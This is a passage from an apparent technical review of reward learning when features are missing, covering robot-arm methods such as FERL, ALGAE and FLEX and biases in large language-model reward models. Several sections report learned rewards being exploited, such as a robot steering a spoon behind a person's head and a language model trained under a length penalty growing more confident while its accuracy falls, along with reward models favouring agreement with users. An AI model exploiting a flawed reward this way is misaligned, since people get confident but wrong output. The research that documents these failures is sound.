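If the robot wrongly diagnoses height as a neglected feature, it discards a good estimate of −0.3 and ignores height until the answers to its questions restore it. In the simulations, this kind of mistake made the method worse than a version with the correct diagnosis even before it had asked any questions.

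Directing people's attention also has a drawback. Someone who judges only the distance to the laptop doesn't reveal how much extra tilt they would accept for more clearance. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with the instruction peaked after a few questions and then declined. The weight vector's length is limited, so the other weights had to shrink as the weight on the neglected feature grew. In the example above, this happens to tilt and height once the laptop weight passes about −0.74. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

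### A feature that stays behind when the laptop moves

A robot that learns its features from data may not know which object each feature belongs to. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vase that stood on the laptop during training. If the laptop moves and the vase stays, the robot cannot tell whether a feature should move with the laptop or stay with the vase.

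Suppose the person pushes the arm away from the laptop in its new position. The robot's features are all zero there, so none explains the push and $\beta$ is low, just as if the laptop feature were missing. The robot then shifts both its planned route and the corrected route to where the laptop used to be, recalculates the features, and estimates $\hat\beta$ for each one from the wasted effort, as before.

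In the simulated test, the robot had one feature for the laptop and one for a vase elsewhere on the table. On the shifted routes, the push lowered the laptop feature's total from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature stayed at zero. Leaving the vase feature unchanged takes no push, so a person concerned about the vase would have wasted all their effort. For the laptop feature, the person gave the smallest push that would produce the change. In the formula for $\hat\beta$, with seven joints, an effort cost of 1 and a push of size 2, the vase feature scores about 0.9 and the laptop feature's score has no upper limit. The robot concludes that the laptop feature belongs to the object that moved, and shifts it to the new position. If every feature scores low, the robot concludes that a feature is missing.

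The test assumes that each push concerns one feature and that the robot knows which object moved, though it can also try several objects in turn. Someone must set the threshold between low and high confidence beforehand. The test can also give a wrong result by coincidence. If the laptop now stands next to a candle, for which the robot has no feature, the robot may mistake a push meant to avoid the candle for a push away from the laptop. Lourenço and colleagues demonstrated the method only in simulation, with two objects and two features.

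An object can also change in appearance instead of position. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs that crashes when fetching a glass one. The user demonstrates the task once. The robot then searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made its existing behaviour match the demonstration, such as turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and asks the user whether that difference should matter. If the user says no, the robot copies the demonstration with the mug in every available material and trains on the copies. If the user says yes, the material is part of what they want, so the robot should not be trained to ignore it. This robot imitates actions instead of learning a reward, but the same question would separate the same two causes for a learned feature.

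### A feature that nobody listed

The variance test checks only the features on a supplied list of candidates. If the list contains tilt and height but not the laptop, the test has no laptop variance to calculate and cannot find the omission, however many demonstrations the person gives. It may also point to the wrong feature. If the person lifts the mug over the laptop on some trips and steers around it on others, height varies widely, so the robot asks about height. A language model can suggest more candidates, but the test still cannot find a feature that is missing from the longer list.

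The evidence that a feature is missing is therefore indirect. It consists of input from the person that no weights can explain, and that neither a different choice set nor a shifted feature explains. Concluding too early that a feature is missing also causes problems. Lourenço and colleagues warn that a robot that learns a new feature whenever an old one fails to generalise will keep accumulating features, along with the spurious correlations they bring. They leave open how to tell whether low confidence comes from the features or from a wrong model of how people choose.

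## Adding the missing feature

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, somebody has to add it. An engineer could code it, but the person who notices the problem is usually the robot's user, so much of the research is on how users can teach the robot a feature themselves.

Given more demonstrations, a neural network that works from raw measurements could in principle learn the whole reward function, including the feature nobody listed, but it would need a lot of data. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains why. A single demonstration that goes around the laptop could just as well mean that the person always keeps the cup upright, or likes curved paths. The network has to learn both what matters and how much it matters from the same demonstrations.

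### Feature traces

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns the missing feature separately from the reward. When low confidence suggests that a feature is missing, the robot asks the person for feature traces. To teach the laptop feature, the person holds the robot's arm directly over the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it outwards until they are comfortable with the distance. To teach cup angle, they start with the cup upside down and turn it upright. Traces in different directions and from different heights are more useful than ten repeats of the same movement.

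The person never has to put a number on the feature, which people do unreliably. They only have to make sure that it gets weaker along the way. Each state in a trace should therefore have a higher feature value than every later state, so a trace with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ contains

$$\binom{n+1}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

ordered pairs. With 40 states, that is $40 \times 39/2 = 780$ pairs from a single movement, and ten such traces give 7,800. They are worth much less than 7,800 separate answers, though, because the 39 pairs of neighbouring states already imply all the others.

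The feature itself is a small neural network $\phi$ that turns the raw state into a number between 0 and 1. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, applied to feature values instead of rewards. If $\Delta = \phi(s) - \phi(s')$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{s \succ s'} \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s \sim s'} \Big[\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta}\big) + \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\Delta}\big)\Big].$$

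The first sum covers the ordered pairs and gets smaller as the values fall more clearly along each trace. Its logistic form allows for a hand that briefly moves back towards the laptop. The second sum covers ties and is smallest when both states have the same value. The feature should be at full strength at the start of every trace and at zero at the end, so every pair of starting states and every pair of final states counts as a tie. Ten traces produce only 90 ties but thousands of ordered pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeat each tie five times and multiply its loss by ten.

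Traces fix the order of the states, but not how quickly the feature falls from one end to the other. Halfway between the laptop and the chosen distance, values of 0.5 and 0.25 fit the person's movements equally well. The difference can matter when the robot later adds up the feature over a whole route.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that started the process. In the earlier example, a push away from the laptop gave height an unwanted weight of +1. The robot now also measures that the push lowered the laptop total by, say, 3, more than it changed the height total. Under the one-feature rule, with the same step size of 0.5, the laptop weight becomes $0.5 \times (-3) = -1.5$ and the height weight does not change.

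### What ten traces achieved

Bobu and colleagues first taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. They measured the error of each learned feature on 10,000 states spread across the arm's whole reach, many of them far from any trace. As they added traces, the error fell and the results depended less on which traces they used. The hardest feature to learn was one that penalised passing between two objects. The network learned its rough shape but not the detail.

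They then compared complete reward functions in three tasks. In each task, the robot's feature set included cup angle, which did not affect the true reward, and one feature that did. It lacked a third feature, which had the same weight in the true reward as the second. Depending on the task, the missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table, or closeness to a person. The baseline was a deep version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trained a network on demonstrations and also gave it the known features as input.

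FERL received up to ten traces, and the other method received up to ten demonstrations. The demonstrations were longer, averaging 61 states against 39 for the traces, and Bobu and colleagues chose them to be as informative as possible. FERL also used pushes to set the weights. Its reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and kept improving with more traces, while the other method's reward showed no such trend with more demonstrations. With ten inputs each, FERL's reward also produced better routes between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions (p = 0.0001).

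Traces probably helped because they cover places that a good demonstration avoids. Somebody demonstrating the task has no reason to linger over the laptop, so demonstrations give the network few examples of what is wrong with being there. Testing on states from all over the workspace favours this kind of coverage, but traces also led to better routes, which suggests that the coverage is useful in practice too.

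Because of the pandemic, the 12 people in the user study used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. After practising on another feature, each person gave ten traces for each of the three features. The features they taught were far closer in quality to those taught by experts than to an untrained network, and the difference from the experts' features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Rewards built on these features still outperformed the network trained on demonstrations that experts gave with the physical arm, although experts also supplied the corrections used to set FERL's weights.

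All 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a mug away from a laptop presumably knows why, but may find it harder to turn that reason into a movement from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, especially if the feature is something like comfort.

The raw measurements consisted of 27 position coordinates, three for each of seven joints and two objects, and nine numbers describing the orientation of the robot's hand. When Bobu and colleagues trained the network on all 36 together, it picked up coincidences between positions and orientations, and the learned features for closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop that had moved since training became much worse. They therefore trained on positions or orientations alone. An automatic rule tried both on half the traces and kept whichever predicted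 the other half better, which was the correct choice about 85 per cent of the time. Without this rule, somebody has to tell the robot which kind of measurement the feature depends on.

The 2022 version no longer assumes that the robot already knows most features. The person teaches all of them, one at a time, and then demonstrates the task so that the robot can learn the weights. This method outperformed the deep network most of the time, but the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation. It also takes more effort, because three features at ten traces each require 30 traces before the first demonstration.

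### Learning the reward without any features

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, instead removed the feature list. Their robot trains a network to map states directly to rewards, assuming that the person's behaviour is better than similar alternatives. For a demonstration, the robot adds smooth random bends to copies of the route and trains the network to score the original above the copies. For a correction, it trains the network to score the correction above both the stretch of route it replaced and bent copies of the correction. Comparisons between two routes need no copies. The robot trains three networks this way and follows the route with the highest combined score.

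Mehta and Losey compared this unified method with FERL on a real arm with six joints, taught by ten simulated people. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright, so each task depended on two features. Both methods received one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for every missing feature, and these did not count towards its 20 inputs. (The discussion of the results describes FERL as learning the feature from its first four interactions, so the exact amount is uncertain.)

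When the robot knew both features, FERL did better than the unified method on two tasks, with no significant difference on the third. When one or both features were missing, the unified method had lower regret on all three tasks, even though FERL had extra traces.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict Bobu and colleagues' result, because the two experiments tested different things. The method that Bobu and colleagues compared with FERL learned only from demonstrations, whereas the unified method received 19 corrections from the simulated person. Bobu and colleagues also tested rewards throughout the workspace, while Mehta and Losey measured regret on the task the person was teaching. A network can do well on that measure even if its reward is accurate only near the taught route. Neither experiment compared the two methods after someone had moved the laptop, when a separate laptop feature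 should help most.

Another of Mehta and Losey's simulations shows more clearly the harm an incomplete feature list can do. In it, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then answered ten comparisons. A method with all three relevant features beat the unified method. With one feature removed, the same method got worse as it received more answers, because it treated each answer as evidence about the other two features.

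The unified method also did well with fifteen real participants, five for each of three tasks, who gave six inputs per method. It had lower regret than two of the three other methods on every task, and than all three on one task. The comparison did not include FERL. As with the awkward joystick, though, a physical limit can be mistaken for a preference. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who cannot reach the far side of the table, so all their demonstrations stop short.

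### Asking which behaviours are alike

People sometimes know that two routes differ in a way that matters but can't name the feature. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people to look at three routes and pick the two most similar. A person who cares about staying low and clear of the laptop should pair two routes that do both, even if the routes look quite different.

A network then assigns each route a short list of numbers, which serve as its features. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two such lists, $P_1$ and $P_2$ the routes the person paired, and $N$ the one left over. The training loss for one answer is

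$$\max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + m,\; 0\big) + \max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_2,N) + m,\; 0\big).$$

The loss reaches zero once the odd one out is at least the margin $m$ further from each of the paired routes than they are from each other. The robot can reuse the resulting features for different people and tasks, and it learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons.

Learning features from similarity judgements takes many answers. In tests on a simulated arm, with each route described by 2,037 raw numbers, the features were of little use after 100 judgements. After 1,000, rewards built on them predicted preferences better than rewards from every other method tested, including networks that had learned their features from the same number of ordinary preference comparisons. Those networks often did worse than one with random features, apparently because they had learned coincidental patterns.

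In the study with real people, the researchers pooled 100 judgements from each of ten participants. The learned features predicted height and closeness to the laptop with about half the error of random ones. They also made rewards easier to learn, even for a person whose judgements the researchers had left out, but the gain was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found that the camera angle changed how similar routes looked. Others did not know how to weigh differences in height against differences in distance to the laptop, so their answers partly reflected how much each feature mattered to them, which the method was supposed to learn later.

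### Letting a language model propose the feature

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about things like coffee and laptops, so it can often infer the reason for a detour. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use this in ALGAE, the method they present in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. The robot plans the best route under its current reward and gives it to the language model alongside the person's demonstration. The model names the feature that best explains the difference and writes code to compute it. The robot adds the feature, refits the weights to the demonstrations, and repeats the process if its route is still wrong.

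Peng and colleagues tested the learned rewards on a simulated arm after moving the relevant object. A score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst.

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Best result from a description of the task alone | Network on raw measurements | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
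| Cup angle | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Closeness to a person | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The second column of results comes from asking the language model to list features, with or without weights, before seeing any demonstration. It tended to list too many. Seeing the contrast between two routes helped a great deal with the laptop but not at all with the person.

The test was fairly easy for the language model. The prompt for the arm mentioned only a person, a laptop and a tabletop, and it described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, so there were few features to choose from. ALGAE also checked its route against the true features to determine when to stop, but a robot in someone's home would not have access to those features. However, ALGAE's lead over the best rival grew in a test with a four-legged robot in a more cluttered room, with three demonstrations per task.

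*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, in which a robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop may not do the same for a phone. GIFT uses a language model to describe the intention behind the demonstrations, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics, and to judge whether a new object plays the same role. If a phone does, the robot treats it like the laptop, without any change to the features or weights. In tests on more than 50 unfamiliar objects, GIFT was better at predicting which of two routes a simulated person preferred than methods that matched objects by appearance or name. It beat the next best method by about 7 per cent in two simpler tasks and 20 per cent in two harder ones. GIFT extends existing features to new objects but doesn't add missing ones, such as cup angle for a robot that has never measured it.

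The user can also say what went wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to turn such remarks into edits to the feature set. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", for example, the model may add a laptop feature, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant bowl feature. FLEX still learns the feature weights from demonstrations.

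The removals keep the list from filling up with irrelevant features, the problem that Lourenço and colleagues warned about. In a simulated scenario that needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 and a version of ALGAE scored 0.69. Over five successive corrections, FLEX reached a high score after one or two and stayed there, while the other methods got worse as features accumulated. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX above ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006). But they were correcting towards a goal route the researchers had chosen and shown on screen, so the study did not test how well people describe their own preferences.

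All three methods used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model would probably name features and write their code more reliably, but its guesses would still be based on what most people want. An unusual preference about a familiar object is not much of a problem for ALGAE. If somebody likes their espresso right beside the laptop to keep the rest of the table free, the model can still propose a laptop feature, and the demonstrations will give it a positive weight. It is harder to add a feature the model would not propose, such as distance from the corner of the table where a toddler tends to grab things. Widening is also risky, because a person who worries about one expensive laptop may not want the arm to take detours around every old phone. FLEX also ignores information about strength, so it does not use "stay even further away" to adjust the weight.

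### Features that depend on the situation

Sometimes the robot already has a feature for distance from the laptop, but that distance matters only when the mug is full. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) have the robot learn an adjusted version of the feature, computed from its original value and the rest of the scene. When the mug is empty, for example, the adjusted value can be the same at any distance from the laptop.

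To teach the robot the laptop feature, a person compares two scenes and says in which one the robot respects the feature better, or that there is no difference. For example, the robot respects it better with an empty mug near the laptop than with a full one in the same place. In tests with simulated users, the robot then needed about a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as with other methods to learn a reward equally well. Every method had 100 questions beforehand for learning its features. However, in the tests where context affected only one feature, the new method used all 100 on that feature, so the person had to know which feature it was. Twelve people were able to teach the robot their own contextual preferences, which varied from person to person.

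A feature trace can leave it unclear which object the person has in mind. If a cup stands next to the laptop, a trace that leads away from one also leads away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes that the person change the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot replays the same route while the person slides the laptop out of the way, until the route is acceptable. Since the arm's height, speed and posture are unchanged and the cup hasn't moved, the laptop must have made the original route unacceptable.

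In the experiment with the cup, every network trained on ordinary traces learned to avoid the places where the laptop and the cup had originally stood. When trained on edits that moved only the laptop, one network learned something close to the correct feature. This network received each object's type, its position relative to the robot's hand, and properties such as whether it was open or fragile. Two other networks, which had to infer these relations from their inputs, learned to avoid too wide an area. FERL's original network could not learn the feature from edits because its inputs did not describe the scene well enough.

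To teach the earlier preference about open cups, the researchers gave ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one, instead of editing the scene. The feature should stay constant along the "no preference" traces. This time, the two networks that worked out relations themselves did best, with almost no error for the closed cup, so no network was best for both problems. The researchers made all the traces themselves, in virtual scenes, so it is still unknown whether users would think of moving the laptop instead of the robot.

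### Choosing between the methods

The right method depends mostly on what the person can express about the missing feature. Someone who can point to the laptop has more options than someone who only feels that a route is wrong. The studies provide little evidence of how often people are in each position, because researchers testing traces, similarity judgements and typed corrections told participants which features or preferences to teach.

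| Method | What the person must know | Human input in the experiments | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | Which feature is missing, and how to move the arm from strong to weak | About 10 traces per feature, then a correction or demonstrations | The network learns coincidences in the measurements; some features are hard to show by moving |
| Unified reward network | How the task should look | 6 to 20 demonstrations, corrections and comparisons | It can do worse than feature-based methods when all features are known; it copies any consistent bias in the inputs |
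| Similarity judgements | Which routes are alike | 1,000 judgements from 10 people, then comparisons for each new reward | Few answers teach little; features may blend together |
| Language model with demonstrations (ALGAE) | How to demonstrate the task | A few demonstrations | The model names a plausible feature that isn't the person's |
| Inferred intention (GIFT) | How to demonstrate the task | Demonstrations with the original objects only | The intention comes out too broad or too narrow; no new kind of feature |
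| Typed corrections (FLEX) | How to say what went wrong | One sentence per problem, plus demonstrations for the weights | Personal preferences that defy common sense; no information about strength |
| Comparisons about context | Which existing feature depends on the situation | 100 comparisons, then a few about the reward | It adjusts features the robot has and cannot add one |
| Environment edits | Which object to move | Repeated edits of a virtual scene | They cannot teach features of the robot's own movement, such as tilt or speed |

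## Whether neural networks remove the problem

A neural network that learns its own features from raw input, such as the text of a response or video of a robot arm, can do badly with very little data. For example, the deep network described earlier did worse than a method that used ten feature traces. But that network was trained on only ten demonstrations, which is a poor test of an approach that relies on large amounts of data.

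The case for scale is that pretraining on vast amounts of text gives a large language model internal features for tone, factual accuracy, coffee and laptops before it receives any feedback, so preference data mostly has to weight them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model only on votes from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. It predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as a model trained on the whole site (62.9 against 62.8 per cent). Its preference data covered only mathematics, so it presumably had most of the relevant features already. On this view, incomplete features are a problem of small networks and small datasets, and the problem will fade as both grow.

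The opposing view is that neural networks only move the limit. A network cannot use information that its input leaves out or, if developers freeze the pretrained part, information that pretraining discarded. If two features always occur together in the comparisons, the answers don't show which of them people care about, however large the network is. Connectivity is a minimum over all pairs of rewards the learner can express, so making the network more flexible can lower it but never raise it.

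### From language model to reward model

For each token, which is a word or part of a word, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its last layer uses this list to predict the next token. To build a reward model, developers usually replace that layer with a linear one that turns the hidden state of the last token into a single score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_\theta(x,y).$$

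Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h_\theta$ the hidden state and $\theta$ the parameters of the rest of the network. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry log-loss on people's comparisons of responses.

If the developers freeze $\theta$ and train only $w$, the hidden state is a fixed set of features (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B) that preference data cannot change. The results for weighted sums of features therefore apply, including convergence to the best-fitting reward. Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity on four datasets using a reward of this kind. Such a reward can express a preference that depends on a combination, such as avoiding the laptop only when the cup is open, only if the hidden state already encodes that combination.

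A small nonlinear network on top of the frozen one can combine the values in the hidden state in new ways, but it cannot recover information the hidden state has lost. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) uses this design when comparisons are scarce. Its method, LENS, compresses each hidden state to a few numbers (16 in practice), adds random noise, and expands the result into an artificial hidden state. It then pairs variants of preferred responses with variants of rejected ones, which adds training data without anyone writing or labelling new text. Starting from 1,000 real comparisons, LENS produced better reward models than methods that had a language model write and label more responses, and it generated the data 18 times faster.

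Tao and colleagues prove that the artificial pairs reduce estimation error if there are enough real pairs and the artificial hidden states are accurate enough. However, they measure this error against the best reward the small network can express from the frozen hidden states, and the approximation error remains. The artificial pairs will also tend to reproduce any bias in the real ones, such as a preference for longer responses.

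Full fine-tuning trains $\theta$ along with $w$, so the feature set is no longer fixed. The network can strengthen a distinction that pretraining captured only weakly, or learn a combination of features it lacked. Whether it "has" a feature then depends partly on how much training it would take to produce that feature.

### Three gaps

Even with full fine-tuning, there are three different reasons why a network may fail to learn what a person cares about:

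| Gap | Example with the mug | Would a larger network or more data of the same kind help? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the feature | The camera's view leaves out the laptop, or two people with different preferences use the robot and the input doesn't identify them | No | Another input |
| The input contains the feature, but it is hard to extract | The video shows how full the mug is only through faint movements of the liquid | Often, especially both together | Supplying the feature directly |
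| The feature is easy to extract but confounded in the data | The laptop always stood at the left end of the table | No | Comparisons in which the laptop stands elsewhere |

In the confounded case, a reward for keeping right and a reward for avoiding the laptop predict the same answers, so the feedback gives too little information about the laptop feature. Held-out comparisons from the same table won't reveal this, because both rewards predict them equally well.

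### What scale has achieved

Hard-to-extract features looked like a serious obstacle in 2022, when Tien, He and colleagues tried to teach a simulated robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*). A proper scratch meant touching the right place, moving far enough between contacts and not pressing too hard. The reward network received all the measurements needed to recognise a scratch, but it did not learn to do so even with more comparisons or more capacity. Performance improved drastically when the researchers added a feature that directly indicated a successful scratch.

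Their standard network had only two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. Results from much larger networks are more encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as well-written ones that contained a factual error or missed the topic, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with checkable answers, including mathematics and coding, the larger models improved on more of the tests as data grew, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Learning some features therefore seems to require both more data and a larger network.

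The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), use even more data. The team collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and trained eight models on a curated subset of 26 million. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model (70 billion parameters) | 76.5 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 73.8 |
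| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.2 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 79.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

In the hard part of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more attractive style, so a reward model that relies on style gets these comparisons wrong. Model size made a large difference on the hard part and very little on the easy part. But the last two models differ by 16 points on the hard part despite having the same size and training data. They differ mainly in the pretrained network they started from, which supports the view that some of the limit moves to that network.

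Curation mattered as much as quantity. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to the small set that Liu and colleagues started from did not improve performance. A model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open model. In a separate test of one round of curation, the average score rose by 0.1 points when language models filtered the data without human guidance, and by 2.3 points when people filtered it.

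Human annotation also improved the average score more when the annotators had more help. The gain was 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had guidelines for each comparison, a search engine and other tools. An annotator who cannot check a fact may well choose the response that sounds better, and a reward model trained on that choice learns to reward style instead of accuracy.

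More data also brings diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the choice of a response as a draw from many options whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such options is, on average, about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ better than a typical one. Since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

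$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt and $K$ limits how far the language model may move from its original behaviour, measured as a KL divergence. If $K$ is large enough and $p$ is ignored, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 25 per cent. The sixfold saving in labels that active selection sometimes achieved would be worth about 7 per cent at 300,000.

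The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other response, whereas a reward model with good features generalises from one response to another. The formula still explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the experiments, which used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments treated the output of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. That model received the same text, so these diminishing returns are not caused by information missing from the input.

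### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Tien and colleagues also found reward networks that predicted preferences very well but produced bad behaviour. They trained networks on 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, with every relevant measurement included.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
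|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, and the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head, where it had hardly ever been in the compared trajectories. Training on a learned reward often leads an agent into unfamiliar situations like this. The network was also probably trained on only a few hundred different attempts, since 52,326 is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form.

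Giving the network more inputs did not help it identify the relevant ones. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, that the researchers removed. Raw input that includes every relevant feature usually also includes many irrelevant ones that happen to correlate with them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, uses the term "reward confusion" for the mistake of relying on these irrelevant features.

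Reward models trained on tens of millions of comparisons still make mistakes of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Skywork, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. For each school mathematics problem, they wrote a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

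All five models also penalised expressions of doubt, even in wrong answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

Some of these biases are easy to correct without retraining. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of long answers and of short ones, took the direction $p$ from one average to the other, scaled to length 1, and removed it from every hidden state:

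$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This reduced the length bias without lowering accuracy on short answers. The same method worked for biases involving expressions of doubt and the order of the answers. When a bias can be removed this way, that suggests confounding. In the case of length, the network represents it separately enough from correctness for the method to work, but has learned the wrong weight for it. The method worked poorly on two other biases, towards agreeing with the user and towards the writing styles of particular language models.

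Removing a bias can also shift reliance to a related feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the scores of the same Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

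Two further papers propose changes to how the network learns. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine the reward from those that should not. The resulting model was less sensitive to length than the models it was compared with, which tended to give long mathematical answers lower scores. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports a model whose scores are unaffected by length but more sensitive to whether a response stays on topic. Both papers tested for biases that researchers already suspected, so either method could leave other biases in place.

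### When the input lacks the feature

A feature missing from the input can ruin a learned reward even if the agent doesn't need that feature to act well. Tien and colleagues showed this by removing information about the food from a feeding task. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without it. But when they also removed it from the reward network's input, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

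For language models, the feature most often missing is the identity of the person judging. Wang and colleagues found that neither more data nor larger models improved results on their tests of subjective preferences. They attribute this to the tests, some of which favour certain styles, while larger models become more neutral about style. Disagreement between judges could also contribute, because a network with no information about who is judging cannot predict how judges will differ, however large it is or however much data it is trained on.

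Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, add the missing input by labelling every answer with an anonymous number for the rater. The reward for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h \cdot \phi_\theta(x,y).$$

A network learns the features $\phi_\theta$ from all raters' answers, and each rater has their own weights $w_h$. For a new rater, the features stay fixed and only the weights have to be learned, which takes few answers.

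The theory favours asking many people a little over asking a few people a lot. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training answers and its average loss over the whole population. With $m$ raters who give $n$ answers each, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln(2/\delta).$$

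$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's answers, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of each person's average loss across people, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Suppose the two variances are 0.04 and 0.01 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, and $\delta = 0.05$. With 100 answers from each of 100 people, the bound is 0.043, and unlimited answers from the same people would lower it only to 0.042. With one answer from each of 10,000 people, the bound is 0.006.

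In the main experiments, simulated people liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The network had to learn its own features because it did not receive these properties. After ten answers from a new person, it correctly predicted that person's other preferences about 70 per cent of the time. A second network learned its features from the same comparisons without being told which rater had made each one, and the researchers then fitted the weights on those features to the same ten answers. This second network did no better than a model without personalisation. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, the average preference is zero, so a network trained on pooled answers is unlikely to learn a length feature.

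Real people's tastes are more complicated than 13 likes and dislikes. The paper's closest approximation to them used existing reward models as the raters, and the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. A new person may also care about something that none of the original raters cared about. The features are fixed by then, so the person's answers lead only to the best-fitting reward those features allow, as with a hand-made list.

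### Judging robots from video

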